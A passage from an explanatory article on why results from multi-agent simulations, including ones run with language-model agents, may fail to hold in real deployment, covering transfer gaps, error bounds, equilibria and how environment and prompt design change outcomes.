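# Transfer of multi-agent simulation results to real-world deployment

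## What it means for a simulation result to hold in the real world

A multi-agent simulation is a computer model in which several decision-makers, called agents, affect one another and a shared environment. Agents may represent households, banks, nurses, power plants or pieces of software. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. The environment is everything in the model except the agents' policies: how the simulated world changes over time, the rules of the institution being modelled, what each agent can see, and how outcomes are scored. Central banks, hospitals, grid operators and AI developers run these simulations because experiments on the real institution would be slow, expensive or dangerous. A simulation result transfers when it also holds in the real setting the modellers set out to describe.

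### How the simulated agents decide

The oldest models run on hand-written rules. *Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Bank of England's working-paper series, uses a standard definition of an agent-based model as a computerised simulation of decision-makers and institutions "which interact through prescribed rules". In *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026), one such agent is a short record (income 3,200, savings 9,000, unemployment status 0) that hand-written functions update as the simulation runs. *FINESSE* (2026) uses the approach to generate long histories of credit-card customers' transactions, payments and account states. These models can be very large. One at the Hungarian central bank covers four million households and the country's whole housing stock. But according to *EconAI* (2026), the rules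 work poorly as the range of behaviour grows, and an expert has to recalibrate them for every new setting.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to behave by trial and error instead of following a hand-written rule. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scheme. In each round, the agent takes an action based on its current state, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many rounds, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Borsos and colleagues describe a model of digital currency in which the banks are learning agents that compete with one another in setting remuneration rates. The modeller has to specify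 only what a bank is trying to achieve, not how it behaves, but the learning needs a lot of data and computing power.

In the newest kind of multi-agent simulation, a language model plays each agent. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes the common design, in which each agent has a written persona, a memory that stores and retrieves past events, and often a planning step before it acts. Such agents can argue, remember and hold a conversation, unlike an agent that is only a record of income and savings. Their behaviour is also hard to explain, and it can differ between runs with the same input. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that they tend to drift toward an "average persona" and that methods for validating them remain "nascent". Some modellers use rules for routine behaviour and a language model for the rest.

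### Policies, forecasts and test verdicts

Institutions take three different things out of these models, and each can go wrong in its own way.

One kind of simulation result is a policy that an institution trains in simulation and then deploys, such as a controller for traffic or power. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) says that replicating the real world exactly is neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy can be robust to the differences. However, the training algorithm looks for whatever scores well, so it may exploit errors in the simulator. A policy trained in a crude simulator can therefore work in the real world while one trained in a detailed simulator fails.

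When a simulation is used for forecasting, nobody deploys the simulated agents. Central banks have simulated limits on mortgage size relative to income, different designs for payment systems, and circuit breakers, which are automatic pauses in trading after a large price move. In one Bank of England model, circuit breakers made sudden crashes smaller and less frequent. Such a forecast is a claim about how real traders would respond to a rule. No robust policy compensates for the simulator's mistakes, so if the simulated traders react wrongly, the forecast is wrong too. How accurate the forecast must be depends on the decision. Predicting how much a lending limit will dampen house prices requires a more accurate model than predicting only that it will dampen them.

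Finally, a developer may run a finished system through simulated scenarios and record whether it passes or fails each one. A simulated failure that would never occur in reality wastes some of the engineers' time. A simulated pass that does not hold in reality matters more when deciding whether to release the system, because it may let a faulty system go live.

### The transfer gap and the false-clearance rate

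The transfer gap measures how far the simulation misjudged performance overall:

G = (simulated score) − (real score)

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from Da and colleagues, who require the same metric in both settings. If the simulation counts a patient as treated when a nurse arrives but the hospital counts from the doctor's first note, the difference between the two scores is meaningless. When higher scores are better, a positive G means that the simulation overestimated real-world performance. For a forecast, the predicted and observed values replace the two scores.

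Authors define the sim-to-real gap differently. Aljalbout and colleagues use the absolute difference between simulated and real performance, which doesn't show whether the policy did better or worse in the real world. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) compares the policy's real performance with the best that any policy could achieve in the real world. By that measure, a policy can have a large gap even if the simulator predicted its score perfectly.

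The false-clearance rate concerns individual cases. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, a study of AI agents in smart homes, define it as

Pr(real failure | simulated pass),

the share of simulated passes that fail in reality.

An institution needs both numbers. Suppose a hospital tests bed-assignment software on 120 simulated admission scenarios, and the same 120 situations then arise on a real ward.

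| | Passes on the ward | Fails on the ward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Failed in simulation | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 98 | 22 | 120 |

In simulation, 100 of the 120 cases passed (83.3%), compared with 98 (81.7%) in the real world. The transfer gap is under two percentage points, but a manager who saw only that figure would overrate the simulator. Of the 100 cases it cleared, 12 failed in the real world, a false-clearance rate of 12%.

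The two kinds of error have cancelled out. Write p for the share of cases that pass in simulation, f for the false-clearance rate, and r for the share of simulated failures that turn out fine in reality. The real pass rate is then p(1 − f) + (1 − p)r, and subtracting it from p gives

G = pf − (1 − p)r.

Needless alarms offset false clearances in the gap. With 12 needless alarms instead of 10, the gap would have been zero and the false-clearance rate still 12%. A harsh simulator that cleared only 60 of the cases, all correctly, would have a false-clearance rate of zero and a gap of about minus 32 points, but it would have held back 38 cases that the ward could have handled. Because a simulator can achieve a low false-clearance rate by clearing very few cases, Zhan and colleagues report the counts of clearances and of cases without usable evidence beside every rate. Small samples add uncertainty,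 since 12 failures in 100 are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate from about 6% to 20%.

Zhan and colleagues also used real equipment to measure the false-clearance rate, the share of simulator passes that fail in reality. Their simulator passed all 240 trials in which a fixed plan switched lights on or off. A camera in the real home found failures in 42 of those trials (17.5%) when it checked within a fraction of a second of the command, but none once the lights had time to settle. These figures come from a few lamps in one home and cannot be used to estimate the rate in a hospital ward or a bank. The rate probably depends on timing elsewhere too, however, and it means little unless whoever reports it states what counted as success, when it was checked, and in which deployment.

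### Where the gap comes from

Liu and colleagues trace the gap to four parts of the agent's loop with its environment: observation, action, transition and reward.

An observation gap arises when an agent receives different information in the real world than it did in simulation. A simulated grid controller may receive every meter reading at once and without error, while a real control room gets some readings late and others not at all. For AI agents, the difference is often language. Liu and colleagues report tests of tool calls, the structured instructions a language model uses to operate other software. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, and the error rate of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. Testing only in English would therefore have underestimated the error rate for Chinese requests. The models often understood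 the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the software expected English.

Simulators tend to offer agents a short list of clearly defined actions and carry them out instantly. In a real deployment, an action may not take effect when the agent chooses it. For example, a compliance check at a real bank may hold a payment until the afternoon, while a simulated bank would send it immediately. Live systems also give AI agents a messier choice of tools, several of them with overlapping functions or nearly identical names.

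A transition gap means that the same action in the same state leads to a different result in the real world than in the simulation. A hospital model might free a bed as soon as a patient is discharged, while a real bed has to be cleaned first. For software agents, Liu and colleagues give the example of requests that time out or return half the data, when the training environment always returned a complete answer.

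The reward gap is the hardest to notice. It appears when the simulated score leaves out something the institution cares about, such as delay or expense. A clinic might train a scheduling policy to maximise the number of patients seen, without accounting for those who return a week later because their visit was too short. If the clinic judges the live system by the same count, G may be near zero even though patients are worse off. The transfer gap can expose this error only if the metric is the institution's real objective rather than the training score.

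Liu and colleagues' scheme describes one agent facing a world, and it includes other people's behaviour in the transitions. For multi-agent simulations, that behaviour should be a separate category, because the other participants may behave differently from their simulated versions even when everything else is right. A hospital could model its beds, screens and targets perfectly and still be wrong because its simulated nurses always follow the software's advice, while its real nurses often override it. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the same weakness in robotics, where designers usually represent humans as simplified agents with predefined movements and basic reactions. A policy can learn to exploit those false assumptions.

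Simulation results can fail to hold even when participants cooperate, because real participants, whether robots or hospital staff, finish their tasks at different times. *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026) describes robots that complete every step together in simulation. Real robots take different amounts of time, so the same starting position and commands can lead to different situations. The researchers reproduced this mismatch in a second simulator to test their policies before trying them on hardware.

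### Realistic simulations and predictive ones

How lifelike a simulation looks is a poor test of whether its results will hold in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments in how states change and what the agent observes, from the performance gap, which is the difference in a given policy's score between the two. A simulator with a small reality gap is realistic, but to be predictive it has to predict the outcome being studied correctly. A hospital model that represents patients only by their arrival times and lengths of stay may predict a bed shortage well, while one in which language models play talkative patients with detailed biographies may get the shortage wrong.

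Larooij and Törnberg, following the simulation methodologist Robert Sargent, also argue that a model needs the accuracy its purpose requires, over the range of conditions in which people will use it. They reviewed 35 language-model simulations of social behaviour and found that many relied solely on someone's judgement that the agents were believable. Believable agents can still produce inaccurate results. In one study they reviewed, researchers simulated Reddit users to see whether an early like or dislike on a comment would lead others to follow. It did, as it does among people, but the effect was stronger among the simulated users. A platform that used the model to decide whether to hide early votes could easily overestimate the benefit.

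Matching past data is better evidence than looking lifelike, but it is still weak evidence. A model with many adjustable parameters can fit almost any record, and several different mechanisms can produce the same overall pattern. Forecasting data that was not used to build the model is a harder test, and some rule-based models pass it. Borsos and colleagues describe a model of the Austrian economy that competes with standard statistical and economic models at such forecasts. This is good evidence that the model can predict the path of an economy, but weaker evidence that it can predict the response to an untried rule. Will Tracy of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, says that the agent-based models of the 1990s and early 2000s helped to explain economic mechanisms but struggled to give practical guidance on specific interventions. He thinks newer models can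 give such guidance.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examines whether an AI agent's test score predicts its performance after deployment, whereas the more common check is whether graders agree with one another. A test can lose validity in its choice of tasks, its simulated users and its grading, and these losses can build up. If the three stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of what the test should measure, the whole test keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban offers this multiplication as a heuristic, not a theorem, and it assumes that the losses are independent. Even without that calculation, agreement between graders doesn't establish validity, because graders who all watch the same distorted simulation can agree perfectly and all be wrong. The same is true of simulators. When Zhan and colleagues used a second simulator to check the first, the two agreed on every case that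 both could judge, but both had cleared lights that the camera showed were still on.

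## Why interaction between agents makes transfer harder

Even with one agent, a simulator's small errors at each step can add up to a large error by the end of a run. Each additional agent is another source of error. Agents also respond to one another, so one wrong number can change how all of them behave.

### Small errors over many steps

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the standard result for a single agent, the simulation lemma. They describe the world as N states, each with an average payoff, and give the probability that an action taken in one state leads to each of the others. Suppose that every payoff and every probability in the simulator is within α of its real value. A policy's score over T steps in the simulator is then within ε of its real score, provided that

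α = O((ε / (N · T · G))²).

Here G is the largest score possible in T steps, and O(...) means "at most some fixed multiple of", though Kearns and Singh do not work out the multiple. For scores averaged over the run, the lemma covers policies whose average has settled within about T steps. G does not grow with T in that case, so doubling the run length cuts the permitted error to a quarter.

The proof treats rare moves separately. An error of 0.001 barely changes a probability of 0.5, but it can double a probability of 0.001. Few runs include a very rare move, however, so these errors have little effect on the average score. For the other moves, whose probability is above some threshold β, the simulator is wrong by a factor of at most 1 + α/β. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its moves, so over T steps the factor can reach (1 + α/β)ᵀ. Kearns and Singh set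 β to √α to keep both kinds of error small, which is why the lemma contains a square.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a later version with explicit constants. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1 at each step. The simulator misjudges them by at most ε_R, and its next-state probabilities differ from the real ones by at most ε_T in total. Over H steps, the error in the score is at most

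ε_R·H + ε_T·H(H − 1)/4.

Payoff errors add up, but an early error in predicting how the state changes can affect every later step, so the transition-error term grows with the square of the run's length. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise concludes that payoff errors matter less than transition errors.

This formula overstates the danger in long runs, because it lets the simulator go wrong again after it has already gone wrong. Lobel and Parr's own bound avoids this double counting:

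H − (1 − ε_R)(2/ε_T)(1 − (1 − ε_T/2)ᴴ).

The table applies both formulas to a simulator that has every payoff right but misplaces 1% of the probability at each step (ε_T = 0.02).

| Steps | Highest possible score | Error bound, standard formula | Error bound, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 200 | 200 | 199 | 113.4 |

Lobel and Parr construct a two-state example in which the worst case occurs. One state gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives nothing. In the first model, the agent stays in the rewarding state forever. In the second, it has a small chance at each step of dropping into the other state, which it can never leave. Institutions that recover from disturbances should do better than this. If a ward clears its backlog every night, an error on one day has little effect on later days.

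The simulator doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, because the version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the error over the situations that the policy meets in the simulator. However, Lobel and Parr show that a policy trained in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the bound, since the simulator may overestimate the trained policy's performance and underestimate that of a better one.

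### Adding agents

For any one agent, the other agents are part of the environment, so a mistake about their behaviour is a transition error. Suppose a simulation has 20 agents, and each independently chooses the same action as its real counterpart 99% of the time at each step. The chance that all 20 match in a single step is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The chance that none has deviated after ten steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, compared with 90% for a single agent. In Lobel and Parr's formula, going from one agent to 20 raises the largest possible error in a ten-step score from 0.44 to 5.24 out of 10.

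Kearns and Singh's original version is even less useful here, because the error it permits shrinks with the square of the number of states. Twenty banks, each of which has either paid or not paid, already have more than a million combined states.

The 13% is a worst-case figure because it counts any deviation as a failure. On average, only two of the 200 decisions differ, and those two may not matter. Deviations can also partly cancel. If the simulator misjudges the spending of each of 20 households by about £10 in a random direction, the error in their total is typically about £45, but if it overstates every household's spending by £10, the error is £200. Shared errors like this are likely when one hand-written rule or one language model controls every agent.

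Deviations can amplify each other too. A bank that pays late may leave another bank short of cash, so that the second bank also pays late. Real people often deviate together, as when a whole shift of nurses stops following the software on a busy night. When this happens, the chance of a run with no deviations may be higher than 13%, but the runs with deviations are worse. The modeller therefore can't infer much about a group from the match rate per agent without also knowing whether the errors are independent and whether they spread.

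### What an equilibrium guarantees

A simulator does not need to match every action if the modeller only wants to know which policies the agents will settle on. In empirical game-theoretic analysis, researchers run a simulator many times for each combination of policies, record each agent's average payoff, and look for an equilibrium in the resulting table. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

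Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, prove how much of this survives when the payoffs are slightly wrong. Let s be an equilibrium in the simulation, and suppose that every simulated payoff is within ε of the real one. If one agent switches to another policy while the others keep theirs, then

real payoff after switching
≤ simulated payoff after switching + ε
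≤ simulated payoff at s + ε
≤ real payoff at s + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because s is an equilibrium in the simulation. So no agent can gain more than 2ε by switching in reality. Learning agents usually reach only an approximate equilibrium. If an agent could still gain γ by switching in the simulation, the limit on its gain in reality becomes 2ε + γ, as *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) shows.

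A small incentive to switch can still have a large effect. Suppose two banks each choose whether to pay the other early or late, and the simulation gives these payoffs (Bank A's first):

| | Bank B pays early | Bank B pays late |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A pays early | 10, 10 | 4, 9 |
| Bank A pays late | 9, 4 | 6, 6 |

If both banks pay early, neither gains by switching to late payment, since it would get 9 instead of 10. The simulation therefore supports a forecast of early payment and a total of 20. Suppose that in reality, paying late to a bank that pays early is worth 11. Paying late is better whether the other bank pays early (11 against 10) or late (6 against 4), so both banks pay late and the total falls to 12.

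The theorem still holds in this example. The largest payoff error is 2, so no bank should gain more than 4 by switching, and the actual gain is 1. But the theorem limits only the incentive to switch, not the outcome that follows. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of the field, shows that if the policies stay fixed, payoff errors of at most ε can change the average payoff by at most ε. Early payment by both banks is still worth exactly 20. The loss of 8 comes entirely from the banks' change of behaviour, and it would be just as large if the real figure were 10.01 instead of 11.

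Checking the simulator against normal operation would not have revealed the mistake. While both banks pay early, nobody sees what late payment would have earned, and the simulator's payoffs for what does happen are correct. The theorem requires accurate payoffs for the choices agents reject as well as those they make. A modeller can at least report how much each agent would lose by switching. By the same reasoning as in the proof, an equilibrium survives if that loss is more than 2ε for every agent. Here the loss is only 1, so the forecast is safe only if every payoff is accurate to within 0.5.

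Few simulations have a known ε. Tuyls and colleagues calculate how much of it comes from running the simulator too few times. They tested three versions of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, using 63 to 133 games for each pair. They could be only 78% confident that every estimated win rate was within 0.15 of the true one, which allows a gain from switching of up to 0.30. For 20 agents with two policies each, and payoffs between 0 and 1, their formula requires about 4,000 runs per combination to get every payoff within 0.05 with 95% confidence. That is about four billion runs in total, because there are more than a million combinations. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number choosing each policy matters, which reduces the combinations to 21. Real banks differ too much in size to be safely treated as interchangeable.

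These bounds are often much too cautious. In one small auction in the survey, 20 runs per combination guaranteed payoffs only to within about 5.6, yet a bidder could gain only 0.01 by switching away from the equilibrium found in the simulation. But more runs only bring the estimates closer to the simulator's own long-run averages, so they can't correct payoffs that are wrong because the simulated banks have the wrong costs.

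### When people respond to new rules

The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a model can forecast well and still give no useful information about the effects of a policy change. The large economic models of his day used equations estimated from past data. To test a policy, economists changed the tax rate or the money supply in the model and left the equations alone. But the equations summarised people's decisions, which depended partly on what they expected the government to do. When the policy changes, people's expectations change, and the equations change as a result.

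Lucas argued that even if the equations were exactly right before a policy change, they would be wrong after it, so more data from before the change would not fix them. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a more limited problem, in which a bound on a learned model's error grows as the policy under test departs from the one that produced the data. The world stays the same in that setting, so more varied data would help.

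Lucas's example of an investment tax credit shows how large the error can be. Existing estimates assumed that companies would treat the credit as permanent. A government fighting a recession wants it to be temporary, so that companies buy machines now instead of later. Lucas calculated that switching on a credit that is usually absent for five years and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect estimated for a permanent credit. For a credit that returned often but never lasted, the effect was about seven times the estimate. He assumed that companies adjust within a year, and he expected a smaller ratio with realistic delays.

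A model can predict data held back from fitting and still fail when policy changes, as Lucas's inflation example shows. Sellers see their own prices before they know how prices in general are changing. When inflation is unexpectedly high, some of them mistake it for higher demand for their own goods and produce more. As long as average inflation stays steady, inflation and output have a stable relationship in the data, and a model fitted to some years will predict the others well. If the government then raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect it, and the extra output disappears.

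The usual reply is to model people's motives instead of their habits, as Lucas did. In the payment example, suppose that the real payoffs apply (with the 11) and that both banks pay late. A regulator proposes a charge of 3 for paying late. A model of habits, fitted to records in which both banks always pay late, predicts that they will continue. A model of motives subtracts the charge from the payoffs for paying late. Paying late now earns 8 if the other bank pays early and 3 if it pays late, compared with 10 and 4 for paying early. Both banks therefore switch to paying early, and their combined payoff rises from 12 to 20.

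This is an advantage, but it depends on payoffs that the records may not contain. While both banks pay late, nobody observes what a bank earns by paying late when the other pays early. If it actually earned 14, it would still earn 11 after the charge, and early payment by both would not be an equilibrium. The modeller also has to know what people believe about the new rule. Lucas thought that economists could assess stable, well-understood rules, but he saw no reason to hope for accurate forecasts of one-off measures.

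The 2015 blog post *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* disputes the claim that models built on tastes, technology and resources are immune to Lucas's objection. Such models assume that people correctly anticipate future prices, which is least plausible just after a rule changes, when people have no experience of the new rule.

Some researchers now hope that language models can supply the missing responses. *LLM Economist* (2025) simulates people who react to tax rates and periodically vote on who sets them, and claims that these votes mitigate the Lucas critique. The simulation avoids the fixed responses that Lucas criticised, but its people and planners may still adapt to each other differently from real ones. The language models learned from text written under existing rules, so they may react to a new tax by extrapolating from the past. Only a comparison with a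 real change of rules can show whether the simulated responses are accurate.

Lucas's objection is also weaker when the policy change is small. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by the economists Eric Leeper, Christopher Sims and Tao Zha that people may take a long time to notice a modest change of policy, and that until they do, their past responses remain a good guide. This is a sensible defence of forecasts about a slightly unusual interest-rate decision, but it does not apply to a new charge that the regulator announces to every bank.

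### More than one equilibrium

A simulation can forecast the wrong outcome even when its payoffs are exactly right. In the original payment table, both banks paying early is an equilibrium, but so is both paying late, because a bank that switched to early payment alone would get 4 instead of 6. The simulated banks may settle on paying early, for a total of 20, while the real banks keep paying late, for a total of 12. The transfer gap is then 8, even though ε is zero.

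The equilibrium the banks reach depends on what each expects of the other. If a bank believes the other will pay early with probability q, paying early is worth 4 + 6q on average and paying late is worth 6 + 3q. Paying early is better only if q is above two-thirds. Simulated banks that begin by choosing at random, and so see early payment half the time, will tend to learn to pay late. The same banks would keep paying early if they had a long record of doing so.

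This can mislead a regulator who has every payoff right. Each of the real banks can earn 11 by paying late against an early payer. If the charge were 1.5 instead of 3, two banks that both paid early would have no reason to switch, since paying late would earn 9.5 instead of 10. A simulation that starts with early payment would therefore show the charge working. But the real banks start with late payment, where each earns 4.5 after the charge and would get only 4 by switching alone, so they would keep paying late unless the charge were above 2.

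A trained policy can also fail because its real partners have settled on a different convention from the one it learned in training. Tuyls and colleagues use a textbook game in which two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a film. Going to either together is an equilibrium, but if they split up, both get nothing. Similarly, hospital software trained with simulated nurses who always collect patients themselves may wait for a real nurse to collect a patient while the nurse waits for the software to send a porter.

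Some groups may never settle. Tuyls and colleagues studied data from Facebook players of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each side divides 100 troops among five battlefields. Among three popular divisions, an even split of 20 troops per battlefield lost to one that concentrated on three battlefields. That division usually lost to the third, which lost to the even split. If players keep switching to whatever is winning, the mix of strategies cycles, and a forecast based on the equilibrium will be wrong most of the time even if it is right on average.

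A modeller can look for other outcomes by starting the simulation from many different points, including the institution's current practice. Another, systematic method is to list every combination from which no agent in the simulation gains more than 2ε by switching. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, citing earlier papers, reports that this list includes every real equilibrium. The list can also include combinations that are not real equilibria. With ε at 0.4, the list for the original payment table contains only the two equilibria. With ε at 2, the size of the error in the example, it contains all four possible combinations of early and late payment.

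## How the design of the environment changes the outcome

Simulated banks can settle on a different outcome from real ones even when every payoff is correct, because a detail of the environment often determines which outcome they reach. Modellers often choose for convenience how agents pair up, whether they act at the same time or in turn, what they see, and when to record the result. A real institution already has its own pairings, timings and forms, and if the simulation uses different ones, its results may not transfer.

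### Who meets whom, and how their choices combine

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested how trading rules affect a small market. Four language-model buyers valued one unit of a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible outcome is three trades with a combined gain of 120. Chupilkin changed the trading rules and kept the values, costs, payoff instructions and participants the same. The experiment ran ten markets of five periods for each combination of four models and five sets of rules, for a total of 1,000 market periods.

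In a call market, everyone submits a sealed offer, and a clearing rule matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. In a posted-offer market, sellers post prices and all buyers choose among them at the same time. A posted-bid market reverses the roles. In a continuous double auction, traders arrive one at a time in random order and can accept the best displayed offer, post their own, or pass. In bilateral bargaining, each buyer is paired with one randomly chosen seller, each proposes one price, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. The table gives the percentage of the possible gain that the agents achieved.

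| | All models | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Posted offers | 66.5 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Posted bids | 66.2 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

Some of the loss in bilateral bargaining comes from the pairing. If every agent offered its true value or cost, a call market would achieve the full 120. Random pairing would achieve 101.25 on average, or 84%, because it sometimes pairs a high-value buyer with a high-cost seller. Gemini's 81% is close to that average. Claude Sonnet's 33% is far below it, so most of its loss must have come from pairs that could have traded but did not.

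A clearing rule can also compensate for cautious offers. Suppose each buyer bids 10 below its value and each seller asks 10 above its cost. The call market still achieves 115 out of 120, because the only trade it loses is worth 5. Under random pairing, the same offers achieve 93.75 on average, or 78%, so the difference comes entirely from how the rules combine the offers.

Posted prices led to fewer trades, about 1.5 per period compared with 2.55 in the call market. One likely reason is that two buyers can choose the same seller at the same moment, leaving one of them with nothing. The side that posted prices also received the smaller share of the gains. Buyers took 83.7% when sellers posted prices and only 14.3% when they posted prices themselves. According to Chupilkin, the side posting prices often made its offers generous enough to win acceptance. A regulator trying to find out which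 side a new trading platform would favour could therefore get opposite answers from two reasonable designs.

The links in a social network determine who meets whom. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a 15-round simulation of 100 social-media users with fixed opinions on AI regulation. When they rewired the network to give like-minded users slightly more links to each other, without changing each user's total number of links, the share of replies and reposts within the same camp rose from 46% to 54%. Whether a study found that most contact crossed between camps would therefore have depended on which network it used.

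### Order, information, talk and exit

The order of moves can determine which of two equilibria the players reach. In the original payment game, banks that act at the same time may settle on early payment, worth 10 to each, or late payment, worth 6 to each. If Bank A moves first and Bank B sees its move, Bank B does best by copying it, earning 10 instead of 9 after an early payment and 6 instead of 4 after a late one. Bank A therefore earns 10 by paying early and 6 by paying late, so it pays early.

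A modeller might make the simulated banks take turns because that is easier to program, and then forecast cooperation that real banks never reach, since they act without seeing each other's payments. But turn-taking doesn't always lead to cooperation. If a bank earns 11 by paying late when the other pays early, Bank B pays late whatever Bank A does, so Bank A pays late too.

Acting in turn also gives each agent a harder decision. In Chupilkin's continuous auction, a trader had to decide whether to accept an existing offer or post one and hope that a later trader would take it. Gemini achieved the full gain in the call market, where a clearing rule did the matching, and 35% of it in the auction. Claude Sonnet, however, did better in the auction than in the call market.

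What agents see affects whom they respond to. In the social-media simulation, Ye and colleagues doubled the feed from five recent posts to ten. Among agents run on GPT-5.2, an index of how far users favour their own camp (0 is what chance would produce, 1 is total separation) rose from 0.247 to 0.277. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, repeated the comparison in October and found a rise of only 0.001. The earlier rise may have been due to chance, since the researchers had not adjusted for the number of comparisons they made. Raising each user's chance of being active in a round from 30% to 50% showed no significant effect in May but a clear one, 0.068, in October, when they used a more sensitive test that paired runs with the same random seed.

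Many real interventions work by changing what people see, as when a platform demotes false posts in its users' feeds. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, point out that a simulation of conversations alone cannot represent such a policy, except perhaps as an extra instruction in the prompt. In that case, the modeller learns how a language model reacts to a description of the policy, which may have little to do with the effect of a changed feed.

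Chupilkin lists communication and exit among the rules that designers set, but did not vary either. The payment game shows why both could matter. In the original version, a bank does better by paying early only if it is confident enough that the other will too. A promise can create that confidence, and a bank that expects the other to pay early has no reason to break its own promise. If a bank instead earns 11 by paying late when the other pays early, each bank does better by breaking its promise. If simulated banks kept their promises anyway, the simulation would overstate the value of communication.

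Giving agents the option to leave can stop an outcome from being an equilibrium. Suppose each of two banks can stop dealing with the other and earn 7 elsewhere. If both pay late, each earns only 6 and would do better to leave, so both paying late is no longer an equilibrium. A simulation without this option might forecast continued late payments when the real banks would have ended the relationship.

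### How the task is worded

A language-model agent learns about its environment through text, so the modeller has to choose words and a layout as well as rules. Ye and colleagues measured the effect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two agents choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

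Each agent had a persona telling it to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit in its opponent's play, and stay competitive. The researchers wrote this persona as two sentences of prose, as a bullet list and as a small table, and ran 30 games with each. The May paper reports that switching from prose to bullets reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2 and by about 1 point in DeepSeek V3.2. The October paper gives slightly revised figures for the change in cooperation compared with prose, in percentage points:

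| | Bullet list | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

GPT-5.2's cooperation rate fell from 98.2% with the prose version to 23.0% with the bullet list. The two versions differ in a few words as well as in layout, so this comparison alone doesn't show that layout caused the drop. But the list and the table contain the same four phrases, apart from their headings and row labels, and GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 74 percentage points higher with the table.

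The bullet list had a larger effect when GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself. When GPT-5.2 played against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies the opponent's last move, switching from prose to bullets changed its cooperation by an average of 27 points. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, the change was 75 points. A plausible reason is that a defection by one copy provokes the other to defect, so a small difference in the first rounds grows.

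The table had the opposite pattern. It changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 59 points against the simple programs but by only 1 point against a copy of itself. The May paper reports that the table persona earned 2 points more per round than the prose persona against the program that always cooperates, which is the full difference between defecting every time and cooperating every time. The table persona exploited that program but cooperated with its own copy. A modeller who tested one agent alone would therefore have learned little about how sensitive the group was.

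The description of the game mattered less than the layout of the persona. Labeling the two choices as fair cooperation and exploitation raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points compared with the standard description. It had no significant effect on Claude Haiku or Gemini, and raised DeepSeek's cooperation by about 2 points. Presenting the history of play as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points.

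How a program handles unreadable answers is also a design choice. Ye and colleagues' program counted them as defection, while Chupilkin's counted them as declining to trade. If one layout produced more unreadable answers than another, measured cooperation would be lower under that layout even if the agents' underlying choices were the same. Modellers should report how often answers were unreadable in each version.

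### When the check takes place

The same result can count as a success or a failure depending on when it is measured. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a home in which a language model controls lights, air conditioners and other devices. In one group of 50 tasks, the user only hints at a need, for example by saying the room feels sticky, and the model has to work out what to do. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 44% of these tasks, fewer than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

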